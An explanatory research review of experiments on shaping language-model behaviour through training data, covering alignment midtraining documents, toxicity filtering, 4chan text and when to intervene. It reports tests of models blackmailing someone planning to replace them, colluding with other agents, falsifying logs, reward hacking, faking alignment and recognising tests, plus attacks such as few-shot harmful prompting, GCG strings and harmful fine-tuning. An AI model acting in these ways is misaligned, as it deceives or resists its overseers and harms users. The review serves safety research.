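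The training documents also closely resemble the test questions. The textbook questions reduce this problem, but Claude wrote both sets, under similar instructions, about the same few concerns. A commenter on the announcement suspected that this resemblance explained much of the effect, and the team's results with fiction partly support him. The team tried adding 881 million tokens of out-of-copyright novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. Another version added 346 million tokens of stories about a virtuous being identified only by a new special token. Both did much worse than the scenario documents. Tice and colleagues replied that stories are mostly plot and scenery, and might contain a twentieth as much direct description of how the character should behave. Either explanation could be right, since the scenario documents both contained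 more of this description and were closer to the test.

### OpenAI's test on a larger model

In March 2026 OpenAI published results for a model of about o4-mini's size. Its team midtrained two copies on part of the published documents, about 340 million tokens per copy, with no other text mixed in. These copies and a third copy trained without the documents then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on maths, coding and reasoning problems. The team left out safety training so that it couldn't obscure the effect of the documents. The copies scored about the same on difficult science questions and programming contests, so the documents did not harm general ability.

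The team then ran three groups of tests, and let the models reason before answering.

On the multiple-choice article and textbook questions, the copy with aligned midtraining scored best and the copy with misaligned midtraining scored worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original study, especially on the textbook questions, and all three copies scored much higher to begin with.

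Seven chat tests covered, among other things, compliance with OpenAI's published rules for its models, deception in conversations adapted from real ChatGPT use, and whether a model would blackmail someone who planned to replace it. Both copies with extra documents did at least as well as the copy without them on every test. They differed from each other on only two. The copy trained on aligned documents behaved better on the blackmail test, while the copy trained on misaligned documents did better on a benchmark of difficult moral trade-offs.

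**Agentic tasks** require a model to take actions over several steps. Some of the tests gave the model a chance to break rules secretly, and others set coding problems that it could pass only by cheating. The aligned copy did best on the tests for colluding with other AI agents and falsifying logs, and worst on one that involved checking long documents. Averaged over all the tests, the three copies did not differ significantly.

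The OpenAI researchers had no firm explanation for why misaligned stories sometimes helped. They suggested that any text about AI misbehaviour may make the subject more prominent to the model, so it learns good behaviour more quickly from later training. This would fit Tice and colleagues' study, in which the misaligned-text model also finished ahead of its unfiltered counterpart. It would not fit a simple version of self-fulfilling misalignment, in which a model copies whatever the AIs in its training text do.

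### Why the two results can both be right

The two studies share documents and some test questions, but differ in most other ways.

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch | About o4-mini's size, already pretrained |
| Added text | 5.5 billion tokens, about 1 per cent of the mixture | About 340 million tokens, with nothing mixed in |
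| When | Throughout pretraining and midtraining | After pretraining |
| Later training | Conversations and preference pairs, some on safety | Reasoning training, none of it on safety |
| Tests | Choosing between two written answers | The same questions, chat and agentic tasks |

Tice and colleagues and OpenAI share only the multiple-choice test, where they found effects in the same direction. OpenAI found no consistent benefit in chat and agentic behaviour, but Tice and colleagues never tested those, so the findings don't conflict. OpenAI also left out ordinary safety training, so its results don't show that aligned documents are useless when combined with it. Its team acknowledged that a larger dose might do more.

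Many of these differences could explain why the effect was smaller at OpenAI. Its model started with high scores, which left less room to improve. It also went through far more reinforcement learning than the models in the original study, which may have replaced earlier tendencies. And because a reasoning model works through a question before answering, it may depend less on what its training text suggests an AI would say. Finding out which differences matter would require changing them one at a time.

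### Later experiments with midtraining documents

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) did part of that work in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, using open-weight base models of 12 billion to 110 billion parameters and up to a billion tokens of midtraining. They invented a world in which an AI assigns trading runs to crews, so that the models could not have read about it before, and did not reuse the published documents. The AI could follow a charter that shares out the work by rules that ignore price, or hire the cheapest crew.

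One copy of the largest model was trained on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter. It was then trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter's crew was also the cheapest, so the examples alone could not show whether the model should follow the charter or minimise cost. In tests where the two motives conflicted, it followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. The documents had determined which motive the model adopted, as supporters of the method hope they will.

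The researchers then replaced 164 of the practice examples, or 2 per cent, with ones in which the AI violates the charter by picking the cheapest crew. The model now followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time. In conversation, however, it still described and endorsed the charter about as readily as before, so talking to the model would not have revealed the change.

The researchers also trained models on documents covering all seven of the charter's rules and on practice examples covering only five. On the two missing rules, the documents raised compliance from 19 to 53 per cent in the largest model and from 26 to 37 per cent in a 27-billion-parameter one. The documents were also less effective when reinforcement learning replaced the practice examples. In a model that answered without reasoning first, the documents gave an advantage of 34 points after practice examples and 8 points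 after reinforcement learning. Models that reasoned first sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

Baines and colleagues ran most conditions once, in an artificial world, and expect that AI companies have better methods than the public ones they used. Still, their findings offer a plausible explanation for OpenAI's results. Midtraining documents seem to have the most influence on choices that later training doesn't determine, and reinforcement learning with clear rewards may leave few such choices.

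Other teams have had more success, mostly with documents that explain principles. Anthropic researchers developed model spec midtraining, which trains a model on documents discussing its developer's rules and the reasons for them before training it on examples of good behaviour. Baines and colleagues report that this can shape how a model generalises from those examples. They also report that another Anthropic team, led by Jonathan Kutasov, improved behaviour on agentic tests not covered in training, and that the gains could survive reinforcement learning. This is the strongest counterexample to OpenAI's negative result. It suggests that the choice of documents matters, though Anthropic's models and data are private, so outsiders can't check which part of the method was responsible for the gains.

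Researchers disagree about whether documents can prevent emergent misalignment. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites work at Anthropic on models that had learned reward hacking, which means getting a good score by cheating. It reports that documents separating the idea of reward hacking from the idea of being bad eliminated the wider misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a less successful attempt. Its documents did convince a model that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour, and the belief held up in debate and under adversarial prompts, but the model still became misaligned after it learned to cheat. Explaining the cheating in the prompt during training worked much better. Members of the original team have since worked with OpenAI's Tomek Korbak on *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026). Baines and colleagues call its finding a qualified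 success. They say documents can influence what a model generalises from later training, but the effect is sensitive to the training settings.

### Should developers add such documents now?

In their preprint, Tice and colleagues recommend that developers "consider" pretraining for alignment, and in their ICML 2026 abstract they recommend it outright. Their case rests largely on its low cost. They generated a billion tokens for about $500, so at that price the 5.5 billion tokens for one model would cost less than $3,000, compared with roughly $35,000 to train the model. Developers don't need to change the training code or filter the corpus, and they can add the documents late in training. The loss of general ability was small in the original study, and OpenAI found none.

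They also argue that it is better to start post-training with a model that already behaves well. Some researchers worry that a capable model might realise it is in training and pretend to accept its developers' values in order to protect its own. A model with good tendencies from the start would have less to protect. This is a reasonable argument for acting early, but nobody has tested it, and the models in the study were too weak to attempt this kind of deception.

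The strongest reason to wait is that the documents from this study have not yet made a model behave better in realistic work. There is also a risk of false reassurance, since in the charter experiment a model kept stating values that it no longer acted on. The OpenAI team adds that the documents might teach a model to recognise tests, in which case it would score better without being safer. This is more than a remote concern, because some of the published documents describe an AI that suspects it is in a test.

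Developers can also use reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios improved behaviour across dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training had not covered, and that the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. If that holds up, reinforcement learning works at the stage where midtraining documents seem to lose their influence. The two methods could be used together, but nobody has yet shown how much the documents would add.

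Adding aligned documents to its usual safety training carries little risk for a developer, so long as it also trains a matched model without them and compares the two on agentic tasks. The evidence doesn't justify relaxing any other safeguard because a model was trained on these documents. It gives even less reason to stop publishing research on how AI systems might go wrong. Filtering out text about AI helped less than adding aligned documents, and two separate teams found that models sometimes behaved better after training on text about AIs that misbehave.

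## Why does leaving text out work for some harms and not for others?

Removing biology text left the strong-filter model guessing on the cloze test, and 10,000 steps of fine-tuning restored only part of the missing knowledge. Removing harmful text had much less effect on behaviour. Maini and colleagues found that, after maths fine-tuning, a model trained only on the safest web pages complied with slightly more harmful requests than a model trained on everything. Li and colleagues found that adding 4chan posts to the training data made a model easier to detoxify.

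Filtering makes a base model less toxic. The puzzling results come later, when developers train or steer the model towards good behaviour, or when attackers push it towards harmful behaviour.

### Toxicity filters and their side effects

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues found an early sign of the problem in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023). They pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters, each on a version of C4 or the Pile with one thing changed. To filter out toxic text, they scored every document with Perspective API and removed those above one of five limits, from 0.95 down to 0.3. They also tried an inverse filter, which removed the documents with the lowest toxicity scores.

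The models trained on the most strictly filtered data generated the least toxic text. They were also the worst at recognising toxicity, even after the researchers fine-tuned every model on labelled examples of offensive and harmless posts. On C4, the strictest filter removed 39 per cent of the data and lowered scores on question-answering tests, most of them unrelated to toxicity, by an average of 2.7 per cent.

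Some of that loss could come from training on less text, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge. But the inverse filter removed about 8 per cent of the text, and the model trained on the rest improved by 1.7 per cent on question answering. Inverse filtering also gave the best results on every test of recognising toxicity. So the kind of text removed seems to matter as well as the amount.

Toxicity classifiers also flag good writing. Books were the most toxic source in the Pile and among the highest in quality. When Longpre and colleagues left books out, the model generated less toxic text but was worse at recognising it.

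They ran each configuration once, so small differences may be noise. They advised developers to favour a model's ability to recognise toxicity during pretraining, arguing that later methods can curb what it generates. They did not test whether those methods work better on a model trained on more toxic text, a question Li and colleagues set out to answer.

### Adding 4chan on purpose

Li and colleagues at Harvard trained two copies of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model on each mixture of C4 and 4chan text. They kept the amount of C4 fixed and raised the 4chan share in steps of 5 per cent.

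As the share of 4chan text rose to 20 per cent, the base models became more toxic and steadily better at judging whether a statement was toxic. Their average on eight standard tests stayed at 51 or 52 per cent, so their general ability barely changed. The models with more 4chan text had trained on more tokens overall, so the team also compared checkpoints with equal token counts. Scores on MMLU, a test of academic subjects, rose from 31.2 per cent with no 4chan text to 32.8 per cent when 4chan made up 20 per cent of the text, then fell to 31.4.

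The team used probes to test whether the models represented toxicity more clearly. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property of a text from a model's internal activity. They trained one on each of a model's 384 attention heads (components that combine information from different tokens), using 8,960 statements that people had rated for toxicity. The probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model trained with 25 per cent 4chan text. That gain is small, but more of the heads reached high accuracy, and the team's steering method uses only the most accurate heads.

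They also listed the 50 vocabulary items closest to each model's internal direction for toxicity. By their count, about 11 were toxic in the model trained with 4chan text and 6 in the model trained without it. This is weak evidence, because most items on both lists are unrelated words and word fragments.

### Entangled features

Li and colleagues' explanation depends on how a network stores concepts. To a first approximation, each concept, or feature, corresponds to a direction in the list of numbers that the network computes for a token. A language model has far more concepts than numbers in that list, so some directions have to overlap. Researchers call this superposition. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of feature $i$ as its largest overlap with any other feature:

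$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} \lvert v_i \cdot v_j \rvert$$

where $v_i$ is the direction for feature $i$, scaled to length 1. An entanglement of 0 means the feature has a direction to itself, and 1 means it shares a direction completely with another feature.

Overlap matters because steering moves the network's activity along a direction. If the direction for insults overlaps by 0.8 with the direction for illness, pushing the activity 10 units away from insults also pushes it 8 units away from illness, so the model gets worse at writing about medicine. With an overlap of 0.1, the same push moves the activity only 1 unit away from illness.

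The team used a tiny artificial neural network to test how entanglement depends on the training data. Three rules each generated repeating sequences from the same four symbols, which gave 12 features. The network had only four numbers to represent the features, so they had to overlap. The team varied how much data one of the rules contributed and trained the network ten times on each dataset.

When that rule's data was scarce, its features were heavily entangled with others. As the data's share grew, their entanglement fell sharply towards 0.8, the average for the other features. The team calculated that the lowest possible value with this many features and dimensions was 0.43.

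By analogy, toxic text is scarce in a clean corpus such as C4, so a model trained on it may store toxicity in a direction it shares with more common concepts. This is plausible, but the OLMo model uses 1,024 numbers per token, while the artificial model uses four. Li and colleagues also measured probe accuracy in the OLMo models, not overlap between directions, so the artificial model is the only one in which they have shown entanglement falling.

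### How much easier is the toxicity to remove?

The team steered each model while it generated text by shifting the activity of 30 attention heads away from toxicity, at three strengths. They scored the output from 0 to 100 with Perspective API and measured each model's loss (its prediction error) on ordinary web text.

| Model and steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
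| Clean text, none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean text, weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean text, medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean text, strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10 per cent 4chan, none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10 per cent 4chan, weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10 per cent 4chan, medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10 per cent 4chan, strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 4chan model is more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it becomes much less toxic than the clean model, and its loss barely increases. The clean model needs medium steering to reach about the same score on RealToxicityPrompts, and it then has a higher loss and still a far worse ToxiGen score.

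The 4chan model's advantage shrinks as the steering gets stronger. With medium steering, it has about the same loss as the clean model with strong steering, and it does much better on ToxiGen but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts. Strong steering raised the 4chan model's loss by 0.61, compared with 0.28 for the clean model. This doesn't fit well with the entanglement explanation, which predicts that the same push would do less damage to the 4chan model's other abilities. But the same strength setting may not push both models equally, so the explanation is unproven rather than refuted.

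Steered toxicity fell as the share of 4chan text rose to 10 per cent, then increased at higher shares, though it stayed below the clean model's. The models' ability to recognise toxic statements kept improving past 10 per cent, so recognition can't be the only thing that determines how well steering works. The team chose the 10 per cent model for its main comparisons because it did best on these same tests, so the reported results are slightly too favourable.

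Few developers steer their models this way, so the results from ordinary post-training may matter more. After preference training, the clean model scored 38.9 on ToxiGen and 29.7 on RealToxicityPrompts. The model with 10 per cent 4chan text scored 27.5 and 13.0, with almost the same loss on web text. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the 4chan model's advantage was only about 2 points.

The evidence on deliberate attacks is weaker. The team ran GCG, an automated search for attack strings, on 200 harmful requests. Without steering, GCG succeeded about 80 per cent of the time against both models. With strong steering, it succeeded 46 per cent of the time against the clean model and 38.5 per cent against the 4chan model. With only 200 requests, that 7.5-point gap could easily be chance.

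### Attacks on the SafeLM models

O'Brien and colleagues wondered why their biology filter had resisted attacks when Maini and colleagues' filtered models had not done so consistently. They attacked two instruction-tuned models from the SafeLM project, an ordinary one and one they describe as filtered for toxic and harmful text. GPT-4o graded replies to 250 harmful requests for whether the model tried to comply and how useful its answer was. A higher score in the table means more harmful compliance.

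| Attack | Ordinary model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Worked examples of harmful compliance in the prompt | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Searched text added to the prompt | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Disturbed internal activity | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Harmful fine-tuning of all weights | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Harmful fine-tuning of a small set of added weights | 0.54 | 0.57 |

The filtered model refused everything when it wasn't under attack. After fine-tuning on 3,900 harmful examples, the filtered and ordinary models were equally compliant. Few-shot prompting, which puts worked examples in the prompt, was the most effective attack on the filtered model and worked better on it than on the ordinary one.

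O'Brien and colleagues repeated the attacks after adding other defences. With circuit breaking, the filtered model resisted fine-tuning better than the ordinary one (0.38 against 0.51 when the attack changed all the weights). With both circuit breaking and latent adversarial training, it did far worse against few-shot prompting (0.70 against 0.09). They concluded that the filtered models were only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning on average and substantially more vulnerable to few-shot prompting.

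This is useful evidence about Safety Pretraining, but it isn't a clean test of filtering. The name of the "filtered" checkpoint that the team links to suggests its training data also contained rewritten pages, refusal dialogues and warning tags. If so, the test shows the combination of these measures failed to withstand harmful fine-tuning. The ordinary checkpoint's name includes "gsm", which may mean it had already had the maths fine-tuning that weakens refusals. That could explain why it complied with some requests before any attack. It would also make the filtered model's greater vulnerability to few-shot prompting more striking, since the comparison would have favoured the filtered model.

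### Knowledge and propensity

O'Brien and colleagues propose that leaving text out works when a harmful behaviour depends on precise knowledge, which a model learns from a small subset of its training documents. For example, a model that has never read how a particular virus enters a cell can't work it out from a general command of English, so removing the right documents leaves it without that knowledge.

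A propensity, such as writing insults or complying with harmful requests, needs no precise knowledge. A model can learn the words for an insult from novels and news reports. Complying with a harmful request uses the same skill as complying with a harmless one, and every example of instruction following teaches that skill. A developer who removes toxic pages therefore leaves in most of what a model needs to learn these behaviors.

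Maini and colleagues and Li and colleagues add that a model may have to understand bad behaviour to avoid it. A model has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones to refuse the first and answer the second, and it may do this better after reading examples of harm. O'Brien and colleagues accept this for propensities but doubt that it applies to knowledge. A model that lacks a dangerous fact can't reveal it, whether or not it recognises the topic.

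O'Brien and colleagues present this as speculation. It fits their results and the toxicity results, but the two sets of results came from separate projects with different models, filters, attacks and attacker goals. The SafeLM models also had post-training, which the biology models did not. No experiment has removed both a body of knowledge and a propensity from the same model and attacked both in the same way.

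### Cases that don't fit neatly

Text about AI is one hard case. Choosing whether to deceive a developer looks like a propensity rather than knowledge, yet removing this text made a base model's choices less misaligned. Tice and colleagues suggest that models learn general statements from their training text and later apply them in new situations. If so, a model that expects an AI assistant to deceive people has learned something close to a fact about AI assistants, and removing the source can weaken that expectation.

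That study's other results fit O'Brien and colleagues' explanation better. Good examples helped far more than filtering did, and training on text about badly behaved AIs did no lasting harm.

A model can sometimes refuse questions on a topic it has barely read about. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, a model trained with medical tokens removed did this with medical questions. Probes on the filtered models could distinguish medical tokens from others almost as well as probes on the unfiltered models, and the gap was smaller in larger models.

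Rathi and Radford argue that this doesn't contradict the toxicity results. A filtered model can detect a medical question by its unfamiliar words, but toxic text mostly uses familiar ones, so recognizing it depends on how the words are used and might require exposure to toxic text. If they are right, a model that can detect only that a topic is unfamiliar can't treat different missing topics differently.

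Some interventions on the training data do reduce propensities considerably. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) presents a method that estimates how much each training token contributes to a model's toxicity and suppresses the influence of the worst ones during training. The method cut toxicity by up to ten times compared with uncensored models and up to three times compared with standard alignment methods such as preference training. It goes beyond filtering because it trains the model against toxic tokens instead of leaving them out. Still, the result is evidence against the general claim that toxicity has to be dealt with after pretraining.

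Filtering can fail for knowledge too. After researchers removed every harmful statement from the artificial medical corpus from Tsinghua University, a model still worked out harmful answers from harmless facts.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The medical corpus and the AI documents both suggest that the type of harm may matter less than whether a model can still learn it from the remaining text. A researcher could separate these two factors by inventing four bodies of text whose content appears nowhere else in the corpus, and removing a different one from each model's training data.

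| | Remaining text can't supply it | Remaining text can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The effects of an invented drug that no other page mentions | A harmful fact that follows from harmless ones |
| Propensity | The habits of an invented kind of character that appears only in the removed pages | Insulting people from an invented town in ordinary words |

The researcher would then fine-tune each model to restore what it lacked and count the tokens needed. If the distinction between knowledge and propensity is right, both kinds of knowledge should return slowly and both propensities quickly. If supply matters instead, everything in the left-hand column should return slowly and everything in the right-hand column quickly.

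Testing the role of recognition would take one more model, trained to read the insults but not to predict them, as Wang and colleagues did with toxic posts. The researcher would give the same preference training to this masked model, a model trained normally on the insults, and a model that never saw them, then compare the three. If recognition makes a propensity easier to control, the masked model should do at least as well as the one trained normally. If it does no better than the model that never saw the insults, preference training may work best when a model already produces the bad behaviour and training can push against it.

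This would need six models, including one trained on everything. Li and colleagues finished each of their runs within 12 hours on 16 H100 chips, so training all six models twice at that size would take at most about 2,300 GPU-hours, roughly a ninth of what one 6.9-billion-parameter run used in the study of AI documents.

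## At what point in training must the intervention be made?

If an intervention at the end of pretraining works as well as one made from the start, researchers can download a released base model and train it a little further instead of pretraining their own. At the speed of Tice and colleagues' full training runs, an extra billion tokens would take about 36 GPU-hours. Researchers could also study models they could not afford to pretrain, such as the 110-billion-parameter one that Baines and colleagues used.

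The timing depends on the kind of intervention. Documents that describe good behaviour seem to work about as well when added at the end of training as when included throughout, although later training can wear the effect away. Warning labels mostly work better when used from the start. Filtering out knowledge has to start at the beginning because it must cover every stage.

### Starting after 0, 20 or 60 per cent of pretraining

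Sam and colleagues trained four 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each, varying only when the SafeLM material (rewritten pages, refusal dialogues and tagged harmful text) entered the mixture. One model had it from the first token, one after 20 per cent of training, one after 60 per cent, and one never. Until the material was added, each model trained only on pages rated safe. Each run used 32 H100 chips for six or seven days, about 5,000 GPU-hours.

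The best point in training to start the intervention depended on the test and on how the model generated text. Ordinary decoding here samples from the ten most probable next tokens, while SafeBeam uses the warning tag to drop risky continuations.

| Test | Safest start, ordinary decoding | Safest start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20 or 60 per cent | 0 per cent |
| After post-training | 20 or 60 per cent | 0 per cent |
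| After maths fine-tuning | About 20 per cent | 0 per cent |
| Searched attack strings (GCG) | No clear difference | 20 or 60 per cent |

Under ordinary decoding, the base model that never got the safety material was the least safe, even though it was trained only on safe pages. Maini and colleagues found the same, but the two studies share data and researchers, so this isn't independent confirmation.

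The differences between starting points were clearest after the maths fine-tuning, which used only about 7,500 examples and 4 million tokens, according to the funding proposal *Exploring the benefits of alignment pretraining*.

Sam and colleagues hypothesise that a delay helps because a model should first learn general language and facts, and safety lessons that come too early may compete with that learning and leave only shallow habits. Alternatively, the amount of safety material may matter more than its timing. The model that started at 0 per cent had the material in its mixture for 600 billion tokens, and the one that started at 60 per cent for only 240 billion. Sam and colleagues reply that quantity can't be the whole explanation, because safety didn't improve steadily with more material. But a moderate amount could be best, as 10 per cent was in Li and colleagues' 4chan experiment.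 Separating the two explanations would require keeping the total fixed and packing it more densely into a shorter final stretch.

It is easier to explain why SafeBeam works better with an early start. The method works only if the model has learned exactly which text the tag goes with, and starting early gives the model more practice. Korbak and colleagues likewise found that labels worked better throughout pretraining than in only its last half or last tenth. The results on attack strings don't fit this explanation, though. With SafeBeam on, the models whose intervention started at 20 or 60 per cent resisted the strings much better than the one whose intervention started at 0.

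Sam and colleagues also trained probes to tell safe from harmful text using the activations in each model's final layer. The probes did better the earlier the safety material began, and the effect was much stronger when the material included the tag. This is partly expected, because learning to predict the tag trains a model to spot harmful text. The model whose activations most clearly separated safe from harmful text was not the safest under ordinary decoding. A model can evidently get better at recognising harm without getting better at avoiding it, as the models trained on the most 4chan text did.

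The average score on seven standard tests of general ability, including science questions, trivia and school maths, changed little and was slightly higher with earlier starts. Under ordinary decoding, models whose intervention started at 0 or 20 per cent of training also complied with slightly more harmless requests. With SafeBeam, early starts led to slightly more refusals, but the answers the models did give were more often helpful.

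Even the 60 per cent start is early for someone with a released base model. At that point, 240 billion tokens of pretraining remained, and the model had trained only on safe pages. A typical released model has already trained on ordinary web text, including harmful pages, and none of the four schedules covers adding safety material after that.

### Adding documents about AI at the end

Tice and colleagues came closer to that situation. As well as adding documents throughout training, they made two versions of each model with the documents added only late. In the first, they added them only in midtraining, where the documents made up about 1 per cent of 50 billion tokens. In the second, they trained the finished unfiltered base model on another billion tokens, half of them the same documents and half repeated midtraining text. They call this continued pretraining and describe it as the final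 1 per cent of base-model training, though a billion tokens out of 551 billion is nearer 0.2 per cent.

Both late versions used about 500 million tokens of documents, compared with 5.5 billion for the version that had them throughout training. The table shows how often, in per cent, each model chose the misaligned answer on the article questions. The last column shows results with a system prompt that describes the model as helpful, honest and harmless.

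| Documents added | Base model | Post-trained, no system prompt | Post-trained, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7 | 34.9 | 33.5 |
| Aligned, throughout | 9.2 | 13.2 | 9.3 |
| Aligned, midtraining only | 6.0 | 24.2 | 13.8 |
| Aligned, continued pretraining only | 0.9 | 15.2 | 9.4 |
| Misaligned, throughout | 50.8 | 26.9 | 20.9 |
| Misaligned, midtraining only | 67.2 | 44.6 | 42.3 |
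| Misaligned, continued pretraining only | 73.5 | 45.7 | 42.6 |

In the base models, documents introduced later in training had a larger effect in both directions. This is probably because they were more recent and, in continued pretraining, more concentrated, since half of the data in that stage was about AIs behaving well or badly.

Post-training reduced the advantage of the late documents. Without a system prompt, the misaligned rate rose by 4 points in the model with aligned documents throughout, by 14 in the continued-pretraining model and by 18 in the midtraining-only model. The effect of early documents therefore seems to last better. But the continued-pretraining model's rate was so low before post-training that it still finished within 2 points of the best result, with a tenth of the documents. That gap could easily be chance, and it disappears with the system prompt.

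Midtraining alone is harder to judge because it gave about 80 per cent of the full benefit with the system prompt but only half without it, although it used the same documents as continued pretraining. Tice and colleagues have no firm explanation for patterns like this. They also ran the three schedules without a system prompt on a corpus with most text about AI filtered out. Continued pretraining did best at 11.9 per cent, against 15.6 for documents throughout and 20.4 for midtraining alone. The order of continued pretraining and documents throughout changes with the corpus, so neither is reliably better.

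The late versions lost about half as much general ability as the model trained with the documents throughout. Their losses were concentrated in different areas, and both fell from 53 to 47 per cent on academic subjects.

Timing mattered much more for the misaligned documents. After post-training, only the two models trained on them late did worse than the model with no added documents, by about 10 points. Developers should therefore probably be more careful about bad examples near the end of training than near the beginning. An experiment that only adds bad text to a finished base model could also overstate the harm that text would do in an ordinary corpus.

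### Comparing the two studies

Sam and colleagues seem to favour starting partway through training, while Tice and colleagues seem to find that intervening only at the end works nearly as well as intervening throughout. These results conflict less than they appear to. Sam and colleagues changed how a model encountered harmful web text over hundreds of billions of tokens, and measured whether it complied with harmful requests. Tice and colleagues added a small set of documents about one subject, and measured which of two written answers a model picked. The two groups also use "late" differently, since Sam and colleagues' latest start came well before Tice and colleagues' midtraining would have begun.

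For a model's default behaviour, without special decoding, neither study found a clear need to intervene from the first token. Biderman and colleagues' pronoun experiment supports this, since changing only the last 7 per cent of the training text was enough to shift a model's gender bias. The clearest case for starting early comes from labels, which neither of Tice and colleagues' late versions used.

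Nobody has run both interventions on both schedules, so a developer can't assume that refusal dialogues added in a final billion tokens would work as well as the documents about AI did.

### Do late changes last?

Late insertion lets researchers use any base model, but a real developer would then train that model much more. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, the effects of the late documents lasted through about 4 billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning and the preference training that followed. Other late changes have been much less durable.

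*Alignment midtraining for animals* describes an intervention whose effect faded quickly. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 synthetic documents that associate helpful AI assistants with compassion for animals. The model scored 77 per cent on a test of moral reasoning about animals, compared with 40 per cent for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. The advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning. It may have faded because the training involved only about 5 million tokens, a hundredth of what Tice and colleagues used, or because it changed only a small set of added weights.

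Baines and colleagues used far more text, and still found that the last training a model receives can outweigh it. Between 45,000 and 80,000 tokens of conflicting examples (the paper gives both figures) overrode the effect of 190 million tokens of charter documents. They also invented a programming language, "Python 4", and midtrained models on documents describing its rules. When they then fine-tuned the models on examples that used only half of the rules, the models gradually stopped following the other half.

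Documents introduced late in training can still affect what a model learns from the training that follows. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different documents about their developer's rules, then gave them identical fine-tuning, and the models ended up with different values.

Reinforcement learning is a harder test for these interventions. OpenAI chose midtraining for its experiment partly because it is less risky to try than a change to pretraining. Its researchers suggest that the effects of an earlier intervention might better survive reinforcement learning, but they didn't test this. Geodesic Research, which led the stage study, now says that alignment pretraining is "not a one-size-fits-all solution" under the post-training that companies use. It regards reinforcement learning on long tasks as possibly the most important source of misalignment,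 and is looking for ways to make a model's early tendencies survive it.

Starting from released weights makes some of these tests possible at a useful scale, and Baines and colleagues found a way to avoid repeating post-training as well. They midtrained a base model and added the resulting change in its weights to the developer's public assistant:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{assistant}} + (\theta_{\text{midtrained}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

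They call this grafting. It gives a researcher an assistant with the developer's post-training, which outsiders usually can't reproduce. But the model had not seen the documents before post-training, so they could not influence what it learned from that stage, and grafting can't show how the documents and post-training interact.

Late insertion doesn't remove the need for open data either. Baines and colleagues mixed their documents with an equal amount of ordinary training text, a common way to stop a model forgetting what it knows. The developers of their base models hadn't published such text, so Baines and colleagues took it from Olmo 3's midtraining mixture.

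### Filtering has to cover every stage

A developer can add text at a single stage of training, provided that later training doesn't undo its effect. Keeping knowledge out requires excluding it from every stage, because a model can learn a fact from any stage that contains it.

O'Brien and colleagues' biology filter removed around 3.9 million documents even in its extra weak version. If they had switched it on only after the first fifth of pretraining, a fifth of these documents, nearly 800,000, would have reached the model. Training on clean text afterwards might erase some of the facts in them, but Biderman and colleagues' memorisation test gives no reason to expect it to erase them all.

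A gap in filtering at the end of training is probably worse. O'Brien and colleagues' attack was in effect a late unfiltered stage, in which 305 million tokens of biology papers restored part of the missing knowledge. Their weak filter removed about 5 per cent of the documents in the midtraining data, or about 2.5 billion tokens if those documents were of average length. That is eight times the amount used in the attack. But much of that text was harmless and would have been spread thinly among other subjects, so an unfiltered midtraining stage might do less damage than the comparison suggests. Post-training data needs checking too, because the Olmo 3 conversations that Tice and colleagues used include about 100,000 on science.

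A developer who misses the stage at which an intervention must be made has few good ways to repair the model. Circuit breaking and unlearning are easy to undo, and Lee and colleagues' more robust distillation method takes well over half as much compute as retraining at its strongest setting. A released base model that has already trained on the hazardous text is therefore a poor starting point for a filtering experiment, though it may be a good one for adding documents about AI.

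We still don't know how much each stage contributes. O'Brien and colleagues tested four combinations of filters that differed in strictness, but all four filtered both the pretraining and midtraining data. Comparing a model filtered only in pretraining with one filtered only in midtraining would help separate the two effects. A team with the checkpoints from the end of pretraining could produce both models by rerunning midtraining, using under 2,000 GPU-hours for each.

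## How much can be concluded from a few small training runs?

Nearly every comparison described so far is between one training run and one other. Some of the difference between any two runs is due to chance, and some comes from side effects of changing the training text. The models are also much smaller than the ones most people use.

### The main experiments side by side

The table gives the compute for each run as $6PD$, a standard rough estimate of the arithmetic operations needed to train a model with $P$ parameters on $D$ tokens. It also gives chip time where known.

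| Experiment | Model size (parameters) | Tokens per run | What changed | Training runs per condition | Compute per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues | 124 million | 3.3 billion | Learning rule, including labels for good and bad text | – | $2.5 \times 10^{18}$ operations |
| Li and colleagues | 1 billion | 20.1 to 25.7 billion | Share of 4chan text | 2 | $1.2$ to $1.5 \times 10^{20}$ operations; 16 H100s for under 12 hours |
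| Maini and colleagues | 1.7 billion | 600 billion | Harmful pages rewritten, turned into refusals or tagged | 1 | $6.1 \times 10^{21}$ operations |
| Sam and colleagues | 1.7 billion | 600 billion | When that material entered training | 1 | $6.1 \times 10^{21}$ operations; about 5,000 H100 hours |
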